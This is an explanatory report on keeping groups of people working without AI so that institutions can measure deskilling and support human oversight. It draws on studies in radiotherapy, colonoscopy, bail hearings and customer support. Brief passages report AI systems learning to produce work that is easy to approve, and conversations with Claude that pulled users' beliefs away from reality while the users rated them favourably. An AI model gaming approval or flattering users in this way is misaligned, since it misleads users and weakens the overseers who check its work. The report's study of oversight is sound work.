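# Keeping groups of people who work without AI, as a check on human judgment, skill and values

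## What an unassisted holdout is and what problem it addresses

An unassisted holdout is a set of people, teams or tasks that an institution deliberately keeps without AI help for a stated period, so that it can compare them with an exposed group that uses AI in its ordinary work. Many institutions now rely on staff to check what an AI system produces. They can use the comparison to find out whether those staff could still do the checking when the system is wrong or unavailable.

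A North American hospital system ran into this problem after adopting an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed its radiation oncology staff through their first twelve months with the tool, which the paper calls RadPlan. It drafts a plan for a cancer patient, and doctors, physicists and dosimetrists (the specialists who build the plans) review and adjust the draft. Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. One administrator called the numbers "gold". But a senior doctor said that his intuition was rusting, and a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists admitted that they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

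Nobody at the hospital could say whether these people could still catch a bad plan on their own. The closest evidence came from a workshop where the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to build a plan from scratch. They finished it, but took longer than they used to. This was an unaided test, meaning an assessment that people take without AI, whether or not they normally use it. It was a very weak test because it had so few participants and didn't compare them with colleagues who had worked without the tool over the same months.

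Audit firms have been in a similar position, perhaps at an earlier stage. The UK audit regulator the Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that the six largest firms were still developing ways to monitor how automated tools affect audit quality. A firm at that stage has little evidence about its assisted work, let alone about what its auditors could do without the tools.

### Why good assisted results do not answer the question

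If reviewers with AI find 99% of errors, that figure belongs to the people and the tool together, and a good tool can cover for almost any loss in the people. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a way to put numbers on this. They use the sensitivity index, d′, a measure of how well someone tells faulty from sound work:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

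The measure d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who flags everything finds every error but gets no credit for it, because they also flag every sound item. In the model, d′² for people working with a tool equals d′² for the people alone plus d′² for the tool alone.

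In the illustration, the strongest tool has a d′² of 16 and the most skilled staff have a d′² of 5.37. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, those staff find 75% of errors alone and 99.9% with the tool. If they lost all their task-specific skill, their d′² would fall to 0.25, and they would find about 13% alone but still 99.1% with the tool. A manager who watched only the assisted figure would see it fall by less than one percentage point. The inputs are hypothetical, and the addition rule assumes that people and tool contribute independent evidence and that people use the tool's evidence fully, which real reviewers often don't. Still, it is hard to see how any realistic correction would make assisted results a sensitive measure of unaided skill.

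Gan and Gan also argue that better tools give an organisation a reason to let human skill decline. While the tool works, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so paying for practice looks less worthwhile. In their simulation, where each organisation minimises its expected costs, the one with the best tool keeps no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the tool works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the weakest tool. When the tool first fails, it detects 21.5%, compared with 75.0%.

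So an institution has to test people with the tool switched off. If real errors are too rare to test with, testers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in otherwise verified work.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute for an unassisted holdout, though they are cheaper to collect. People ordinarily judge their own ability partly by what they produce, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI breaks this link because some of the competence behind the output now comes from the system. Its main evidence is an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved law-school-style logic problems. Those with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison norm and overrated their own scores by about 4. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a related mistake on simple tasks, where people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save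 them. At the hospital, self-reported confidence rose in the early months, and talk of rusty skills came later. Some of that talk may well be accurate, but a doctor who feels rusty could just be bored, and one who feels sharp could be mistaking the software's competence for their own.

### Three uses that pull apart

An institution might want a holdout as a reference to measure against, a reserve of working skill, or a source of independent second opinions. A single group may not serve all three purposes.

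A measuring reference shows what people's skill, judgment or values would be by now if they had not been using AI. The group working without AI has to resemble the group using it in every other way, including the spread of ability and the kinds of case. Choosing its members at random is the surest way to achieve this. A call for volunteers would probably attract people who dislike AI or take pride in working by hand, and the result would suffer from selection bias, which is distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks in a comparison and those left out.

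A reserve takes over when the system fails, so its members don't need to be typical. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm that must decide how far to keep workers involved in tasks that AI usually does better. If workers cannot easily leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to train to a level where they could usefully stand in for the AI. If workers can move, the firm may favour the most skilled instead, because they care more about what a job will teach them. This is a stylised two-period model, and I would not base real staffing decisions on it, but in both versions the firm picks people by skill, which would make the group unsuitable as a reference.

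Second opinions are useful when the person giving them makes mistakes for different reasons than the AI does. The best person to ask might have trained elsewhere or use an unfashionable method, and so tell us little about the average colleague.

If the hospital puts its six best planners in the holdout and drills them every week on a simulator, they would make a good reserve, but the staff who use AI would look as if they had lost skill even if they had lost none. Six planners chosen at random would be a fairer comparison, but six average planners cannot carry the caseload of five sites when the software goes down. If the six also give second opinions on disputed AI plans, they will spend their weeks reading the tool's work and arguing about it with the people who use it. This is spillover, the influence of AI on people who are supposed to be working without it. Non-compliance, in which someone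 assigned to work without AI uses it anyway, is more blatant. A rota that takes everyone off AI one day a week may maintain skills across the whole department, but it leaves nobody unexposed to compare with.

### What can change

Drift is a gradual change in skill, judgment or values that the people concerned may not notice. A reviewer's skill has drifted if she used to find eight of every ten faulty plans and now finds six. Her judgment has drifted if she sends back fewer borderline plans for rework than she used to, though there is no answer key to show which habit was right. Her values have drifted if she used to rank a patient's wish to avoid side effects above a plan's dose scores and now does the reverse.

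Evidence on values is the thinnest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That work documents patterns in which users' actions, beliefs or values became less aligned with reality while they rated the conversations favourably. A satisfaction survey would have missed the change. People also change their minds for good reasons, so a difference from the holdout does not by itself prove harm.

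Three further terms describe what can go wrong with a reviewer, and they need different remedies:

- Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had, through lack of practice. Example: a dosimetrist who planned by hand for ten years can no longer keep up without the tool.
- Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because AI did the work through which the person would have learned it. Example: a dosimetrist joins next year and never builds a plan by hand.
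- Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or missing what it misses, when one's own check would have done better. Example: a physicist notices a flaw and approves the plan because the tool did.

Removing the AI tool also removes automation bias, because there is no advice left to follow, but deskilling and never-skilling remain. Comparing a person's scores with their earlier ones can reveal deskilling, if the earlier scores were kept. It cannot reveal never-skilling, because a new dosimetrist has no earlier, higher score to compare against. She may improve every year and still stay well below the level she would have reached by practicing by hand. Measuring that gap requires people who learned the same work without AI, which seems to me the best single argument for a holdout over simply retesting everyone.

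It is still unclear how common AI-related deskilling is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists as field evidence one contested observational study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. These are weak evidence of whether a given department has lost skill.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where computers ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge anticipated never-skilling too, noting that the automated plants of her day relied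 on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical, but did not propose a comparison group.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little direct human involvement. An overseer must follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions while repeatedly granting permission to continue, and many end up approving without much attention. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the overseer's own knowledge fresh. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop in which, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired overseer's approvals teach the system to produce work that is easy to approve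 without close attention.

This position paper draws much of its support from other kinds of automation, short experiments and users' own accounts. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and replies that judging a returned document is far easier than tracking a plan while it runs. The point about difficulty is fair, but it does not show how much ability overseers lose, or how fast. The proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and planted errors. All of them apply to people who use AI, so none provides a comparison group that has not been exposed to it.

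The comparison group comes from experiments. Clinical trials have control groups because patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the treatment. Online companies do something similar when they keep some users off a new feature, often under the name "holdout". Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, draw on 2015 work by Hohnhold and colleagues, who measured how users' responses to online advertisements change with repeated exposure. They apply the same thinking to professionals, and define a "skilling effect" at time t:

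skilling effect = average outcome at t (AI at every earlier decision, none at t) − average outcome at t (no AI at any point)

If higher outcomes are better, a negative value means that people who have lost the tool do worse than people who never had it. This effect can be negative even when the tool's overall effect is positive, as may be the case in the radiation department. Trials rarely measure this effect. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

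One proposed design gives some people an AI tool throughout, starts or stops it for others at staggered times, and includes a holdout group that never gets it. A more familiar design, the stepped-wedge rollout, gives every team the tool in random order, so late teams serve as controls for early ones until the last team starts and no controls remain.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people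 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not require either person to work without AI.

Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article says how people are to keep that competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they have. Gan and Gan also point out this gap. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy does not fill it. Since this year's amendment, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), organisations must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in each person.

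The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

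Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. With the delay, an institution that starts collecting scores from people working without AI now could have a year or more of them before the duties take effect.

### Partial versions

No institution seems to run the full arrangement for oversight, in which a group is chosen for comparison, kept off AI for a long period, and tested alongside colleagues who use it. Parts of it do exist. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that staff must handle before they get access to AI, and rules that make people commit to a judgment before they consult it. Shell, for instance, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. One participant at the radiation department chose to make at least one plan a week without the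 tool. These arrangements may well preserve skill, but they don't show how much skill the participants would have had without AI. Trials with a never-assisted group come closer to showing this, though a trial ends and an institution's use of AI usually doesn't. Gan and Gan have proposed a study that would link records of people's practice to repeated tests without AI, but nobody has run it yet.

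## Choosing what to compare with what

A department can test people who use AI and people who never have, and it can test each group with the tool or without it. Suppose a hospital hides faulty treatment plans among sound ones and counts how many each group of reviewers catches, with false alarms equally common throughout. These are invented results:

| | Tested with AI | Tested without AI |
|---|---|---|
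| Exposed group | 90% | 70% |
| Never exposed | 86% | 78% |

Exposed reviewers catch 90% with the tool, and reviewers who never used AI catch 78% by themselves, so the gain is 12 points compared with a world in which the hospital never adopted AI. A manager could easily report 20 points instead, because the exposed reviewers do that much better with the tool than without it. Eight of those 20 points only make up for skill that the exposed reviewers have lost.

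The other differences answer other questions:

- 70 − 78 = −8 is the lost skill, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. For junior staff it may be skill they never acquired.
- 86 − 78 = 8 is what the tool adds for someone using it for the first time. It matches the lost skill only by coincidence.
- 90 − 86 = 4 is what long use does to performance with the tool. People learn when to trust it, and that gain here outweighs whatever their lost skill costs them while it is on.

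The 86% is the most awkward score to collect, because the assisted test gives people who have never used AI their first exposure to it. The hospital could test everyone without AI first, then give the tool to a few of them at random. If it only wants to measure lost skill, it can skip this score.

Percentages are easy to read but awkward to subtract, since going from 90% to 95% takes more evidence than going from 50% to 55%. Gan and Gan subtract values of d′² instead. One organisation in their simulation finds 50% of errors without its tool and 91.1% with it, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its d′² rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the tool adds 6.25. They also recommend scoring the tool alone on the same cases. If the tool's own d′² is higher than the amount it adds to people's, people and the tool are picking up the same evidence, or people are not making full use of the tool's output.

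### A standing unaided team

To get the 78%, a hospital needs a group of staff who work without AI. If it picks this group at random from the same staff as the group that works with AI, and gives both groups the same tests without AI, the difference in their scores estimates the effect of working with AI.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, briefly had something close to this. It randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics an AI tool that checks the patient's record during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The study, which OpenAI funded and helped run, covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. The software also ran for the second group but hid its alerts, so the researchers knew which ones those clinicians would have seen.

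Over eleven weeks, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool were apparently making fewer mistakes before seeing its feedback, which is the opposite of deskilling.

This is encouraging, but the clinicians were not working unaided. They knew that the tool was checking them, and they may have learned to write notes that it would accept. Penda also coached them and told them how they ranked against their peers, so some of the improvement may come from the coaching. The comparison group had probably used AI before, because Penda introduced an earlier version of the tool in February 2024 and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. A hospital that copied the design could deal with the first problem by putting the AI group into shadow mode for a week as well.

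A standing team best suits an institution that expects to use AI for years and wants to know how that affects skill. The institution must keep adding randomly chosen new recruits to the team, or it will learn nothing about never-skilling. It must also give the team the same training and attention as the people who use AI, or it cannot separate the effects of training and attention from those of AI.

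### Random assignment of single tasks

An easier option is to decide at random, for each case, whether the reviewer uses AI. Each reviewer then handles some cases with AI and some without it, so nobody has to give up the tool for long and both sets of results come from the same people.

A task-level trial measures how much the software helps the present staff. It cannot reveal lost skill, because the reviewers bring the same diminished skill to both sets of cases. In the hospital example, a trial in the first week would show a benefit of 86 − 78 = 8 points, and a trial a year later would show 90 − 70 = 20. The manager might conclude that the software had improved, when 4 of the extra 12 points came from people using it better and 8 from people getting worse without it. If task-level trials show a growing benefit, the hospital should therefore test unaided skill before treating the growth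 as good news.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a trial with the same limitation. In a randomised crossover study, 101 US physicians worked on cases under three conditions: no AI, a chat interface with the model GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked. They did better under both conditions that allowed AI. Some physicians who could use AI didn't, and the gap between users and non-users was larger still, but that comparison is subject to selection bias because the physicians chose whether to use AI. The trial supports giving physicians AI for such cases, but it does not show whether earlier use of AI had changed what they could do alone.

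### People alone, AI alone, or both

Randomising the advice can also show whether an institution should let the AI decide by itself. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised advice in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must either release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. In each of the 1,891 first-arrest cases the researchers analysed, the judge had a 50% chance of seeing the recommendation.

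The researchers could directly count the cases where the judge released someone who then committed a new crime. They could not count unnecessary bail, because nobody knows what a person would have done if released without it. But they could work out how much the advice changed the number of such mistakes, because randomisation makes the number of people who would stay out of trouble if released about the same in both halves of the experiment. If each half has 1,000 cases and 750 such people, and the judge releases 600 of them without the advice and 620 with it, unnecessary bail falls from 150 to 130. The researchers can see the 600 and the 620 but not the 750, and the fall is 20 whatever that total is.

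If w is how bad unnecessary bail is compared with releasing someone who commits a crime, then:

change in harm from mistakes = change in share released who offend − w × change in share released who do not offend

The formula never decided a case alone, but the researchers could compute its recommendation for every case. When the formula recommended bail and the judge released the person, the researchers know how that person behaved. When the formula recommended bail and the judge demanded it, the unknown outcome affects both equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. When the formula recommended release and the judge demanded bail, the researchers can assume first that all these people would have behaved well if released, and then that all would have behaved badly. This gives a range instead of a single figure. The range is narrower when the judge and the formula agree more often.

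Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. Using the formula alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge demanded, and so would using Llama 3, an older open language model that the researchers gave the same information. The researchers preferred the judge alone to the formula alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release, but the result was unclear for lower values. They used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases and present the results as an illustration of the method. Results for a simple formula and an old model are a poor guide to what current AI would do.

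A more basic limitation for studying drift is that the method assumes seeing advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted the analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. But a judge who has come to rely on the scores would still have that habit when the score is hidden. "Human alone" in this design means a person who has been exposed to the advice and works without it for one case, which corresponds to the hospital's 70% rather than its 78%.

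### Stepped-wedge rollout

For the study mentioned at the end of the last section, Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge rollout, in which teams get the tool in random order. Everyone would take a test before the rollout and another afterwards without the tool. Researchers would randomise clusters of teams, to limit spillover between neighbours, and record how much people practise, train and rely on the tool. A second randomisation would give some teams extra training, to see whether it prevents a decline in skill. The theory predicts a decline only where the tool cuts effective practice enough, so if unaided scores held steady while practice fell, that would be evidence against the theory's assumption about how skill is lost.

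*Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) distinguishes calendar time, which is the same for every team, from exposure time, which starts when a team gets the treatment. Analysts have traditionally assumed that a treatment works at once and that its effect then stays constant. If the effect builds up with exposure, an estimate based on this assumption can have the wrong sign.

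An invented example shows how this could happen with skill. Using AI lowers a team's unaided scores by 1 point in the first quarter and by 7 more in the second. Team A starts a quarter before team B. In the quarter when team B starts, its score drops from 78 to 77, while team A's drops from 77 to 70. An analyst who assumes that the tool had finished affecting team A will attribute its 7-point fall to something that affected every team that quarter. Because team B fell by only 1 point, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the tool raised its score by 6. Comparisons with teams that haven't started yet would lower the estimate, but few of those teams are left near the end of a rollout.

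The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each length of exposure. But that can also give the wrong sign if the effect depends on the date, for instance because the vendor released a much better model in June. Lee and colleagues consider the two kinds of change separately, but an AI rollout could well have both. An institution should at least record every version change, and keep the version fixed during the trial if it can.

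This design suits an institution that has already decided to adopt a tool and expects any loss of skill to show up before the last team starts using it. The institution could also hold that team back for another year, which would create a standing unaided team.

### Before-and-after comparison

Many institutions have already given everyone AI, so they can only compare unaided scores now with scores from before AI was introduced. If the hospital's reviewers caught 78% of faulty plans two years ago and catch 70% now, the hospital has good reason to worry. But if a new plan format had made errors easier to spot and added 3 points to everyone's score, the reviewers would now catch 73%, and an 8-point loss of skill would look like a 5-point loss.

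The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier has this weakness. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists published objections to the study, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Gan and Gan add that such a comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or from longer-term trends.

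This makes a before-and-after comparison reasonable as a warning but poor as a measurement. It works best when the same people take both tests, on cases of similar difficulty. An institution that has not yet adopted AI should test everyone without AI now, whichever design it later chooses, because it can't collect those baseline scores once people have started using AI.

### Taking the tool away for a period

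An institution can also switch the tool off and see how people perform without it. Unplanned outages allow the same test. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant, using data on 5,172 customer-support agents. They found that access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. During occasional unexpected outages, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed agents who never had, apparently because they remembered answers they had learned from it.

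An unexpected outage is a good test because nobody can prepare for it, but its timing may not be random. Gan and Gan point out that a system change or a run of difficult work could cause both the outage and poor performance. A planned withdrawal on a randomly chosen date avoids this problem, but staff may then try harder than usual.

Withdrawing the tool shows the hospital that its staff achieve 70% without it, compared with 90% with it. To find out how much of that gap is lost skill, the hospital still needs people who never used AI. On the first day of a withdrawal, staff may do badly because they have forgotten where the old templates are, and after two weeks they may have regained some skill through practice. First-day scores are better for predicting what would happen in an outage, and scores after a few days are probably better for judging lasting loss. A single withdrawal is enough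 for an institution that only wants to know whether its staff could cope without the tool next week.

### Google's method for measuring learned behaviour

Google combined random assignment with withdrawal to study how advertisements change the people who see them. Users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why simply running an ordinary experiment for longer did not isolate this learning. In such an experiment, one random group sees version A of the page and another sees version B. The groups differ partly because of what users have learned and partly because the pages are different, and the second part shifts with the season and with every system update. Those shifts can easily be larger than the learning. The method removes them in four steps:

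1. Both groups see version A for a while. If they already behave differently, something has gone wrong with the random assignment.
2. One group switches to version B, usually for about three months, while the other stays on A.
3. Both groups then see version A again. The pages are now identical, so any remaining difference comes from what the first group learned during those months.
4. To get results before the end, the researchers run a second experiment during step 2. Every day they draw a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally see A, and show them B for that day only. They compare these users with the group that has seen B all along.

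Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, give a version of the comparison in step 4 that amounts to this:

learned effect at time t = average outcome at t (B since the start) − average outcome at t (B for the first time)

Both averages come from the same day and the same version, so seasons and updates affect them equally. At Google, the learned effect levelled off in each of ten system changes. The results led the company to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) state in *Focus on the Long-Term* that others can use the method outside advertising.

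For hospital staff, version A is working without AI and version B is working with it. Step 3 takes the tool away from everyone and compares 70% with 78%, a loss of 8 points. Step 4 gives everyone the tool and compares 90% with 86%, a gain of 4 points. With ads, the two comparisons should usually agree, because someone who has learned to ignore ads will ignore them on either page. With AI, one can show a loss and the other a gain, because the tool makes up for the lost skill. A hospital that ran only step 4 would conclude that a year with the software had made its reviewers better.

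It should therefore compare long-exposed and unexposed staff with the tool off. It can still get interim results by reversing step 4. Each week it picks a few exposed reviewers at random, takes the tool away for a day, and tests them alongside the unaided team. Reviewers who are picked only rarely will regain little skill from the practice.

Google also had far more people to draw on. It could show someone version B for a day and return them to the pool almost unchanged, whereas a department with twelve unaided reviewers would soon run out. Sadeghi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, offer a method that needs only two groups:

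learned effect = (exposed group's later score − its first score) − (unexposed group's later score − its first score)

They apply the formula to scores collected while one group has the new feature. To measure lost skill, the hospital should instead use unaided scores from before the rollout and from a year later. Suppose again that an easier plan format adds 3 points to everyone's score. The exposed group goes from 78% to 73% and the unexposed group from 78% to 81%, so the formula gives −5 − 3 = −8, the correct loss. In a 14-day simulation, the two-group method estimated the size of the effect with less than half the standard error of Google's method, which had to divide the same users into 14 groups. The two-group method can still mislead if something else affects the groups differently over the year, such as a change in only one group's cases.

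An institution with many start dates can get more from its data by combining all the available comparisons between longer-exposed and newly exposed people, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In simulations, it halved the width of the confidence intervals compared with Google's method.

They also warn about people who leave. In their simulated streaming service, extra ads had almost no lasting effect on clicks per active user, but the service lost value because more users quit. Similarly, if the reviewers who struggle most without AI resign, those who remain might average 74% unaided, and an 8-point loss would look like a 4-point loss. The hospital should keep the last scores of reviewers who leave and check whether more people are leaving one group than the other.

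### The cheapest adequate design for each question

The last column shows which scores from the hospital example each design compares.

| Question | Cheapest adequate design | Scores compared |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool help our present staff? | Random assignment of single tasks | 90% and 70% |
| Should people, the AI or both together decide? | Random assignment of advice, with the AI's answer recorded for every case | 90%, 70% and the AI's own score |
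| Could staff cope if the tool failed next week? | One short withdrawal | 70% and the minimum the institution can accept |
| Are staff getting better at using the tool? | Long-exposed and newly exposed staff, both tested with AI | 90% and 86% |
| Has unaided performance fallen, whatever the cause? | Before-and-after comparison | 70% now and 78% before |
| Has AI reduced skill during the rollout? | Stepped-wedge rollout with unaided tests | 70% and 78% |
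| Is AI reducing skill over several years, or stopping recruits from acquiring it? | Standing unaided team that takes in new recruits | 70% and 78% |
| Are we better off than if we had never adopted AI? | Standing unaided team | 90% and 78% |

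## What unaided testing has found in medicine, coding, schools and consulting

Few researchers have tested how experienced professionals perform without AI after months of working with it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths that could turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and marks anything that looks like a growth. Clinics record what each doctor finds, so researchers don't need a special test to compare doctors' unaided performance before and after the software was introduced.

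### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided procedures from roughly three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

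In the study mentioned earlier, unaided detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and it fell at all four clinics. The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days when the software was on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. This was higher than the 22.4% they found on days when it was off, but lower than their rate a few months earlier, when they worked alone. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could replace, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards lost skill. They conclude that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors who work without AI in those trials may be worse than they were before they started using it.

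*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects several objections from other researchers. One is that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which lowers detection, but more of them were men (45% against 38%), which raises it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms made almost no difference, so the recorded differences do not explain the fall. The odds ratio (the odds of finding an adenoma afterwards divided by the odds before) was 0.70 without the adjustment and 0.69 with it.

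The most serious problem with the study is that unrecorded differences between the two periods might explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more people off their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it, over periods of similar length. The clinics' records give no reason for referral for 35% of the earlier unaided patients and 40% of the later ones. If the waiting-list patients were healthier in some way that age and sex do not capture, detection would have fallen with no change in skill. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. Withdrawal times (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out) would have helped to check this, but the researchers did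 not have them.

The average number of adenomas found per procedure, a secondary outcome, fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, while the headline detection rate fell by 21%. The fall in the average was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), and critics find that hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the count varies more between patients, which makes the same relative fall harder to distinguish from chance.

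Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about 0.06 per procedure. This is better news for patients, though too few were found to rule out a large change in either direction. A less watchful doctor would also probably miss small growths first.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry already collects this figure, which doesn't depend on a laboratory result.

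| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed no deskilling, which is accurate, but their data leave room for quite a lot of it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the two phases is 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. To see what the lower end means:

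- Before AI, these doctors found a polyp in 304 procedures and none in 771, so the odds were 304 / 771 = 0.394.
- At the lower end of the interval, the odds afterwards would be 0.394 × 0.76 = 0.300.
- Odds of 0.300 correspond to a detection rate of 0.300 / 1.300 = 23%.

So the Norwegian results are compatible with a change from 28.3% to anywhere between about 23% and about 31%. The Polish rate fell by 6 points, slightly more than the largest fall in that range.

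The Norwegian trial still does not refute the Polish study. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 has an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Both this interval and the Norwegian one include an odds ratio of 0.8, or a fall from about 28% to 24%. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the apparent disagreement. The comparison is also loose, because the Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian one counted polyps above a certain size, and the Norwegian figure of 0.93 does not adjust for differences between patients.

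The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of a change in who did the procedures. In the last phase, three of the seven doctors did 14, 17 and 25 procedures, while two of the stronger detectors did 112 and 132. If each doctor had done the same share as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%. The trial's own model, which adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which is consistent with a final rate anywhere from about 27% to 39%.

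The two studies also differed in timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. This is plausible, since the Norwegian doctors had time to get back into practice during the last phase. But the experienced ones found no more polyps with the software than without it, and some doctors disliked its alert sound. The doctors may therefore never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

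### What a never-exposed group would have settled

Neither study had a group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months. This matters more than any of the objections above, because data from such a group would have resolved most of them.

In Poland, the researchers could have left the software off throughout for a randomly chosen half of the doctors in each clinic. Those doctors would have seen the same waiting-list patients after January and had the same busier schedule. If their detection rate had also dropped to about 22%, the cause would be the patients or the workload, whereas if it had stayed near 28%, the likely cause would be AI. A rate of 25% would suggest that about half of the 6-point fall came from AI. The same group would also have shown why the doctors did worse with the software than they had without it before.

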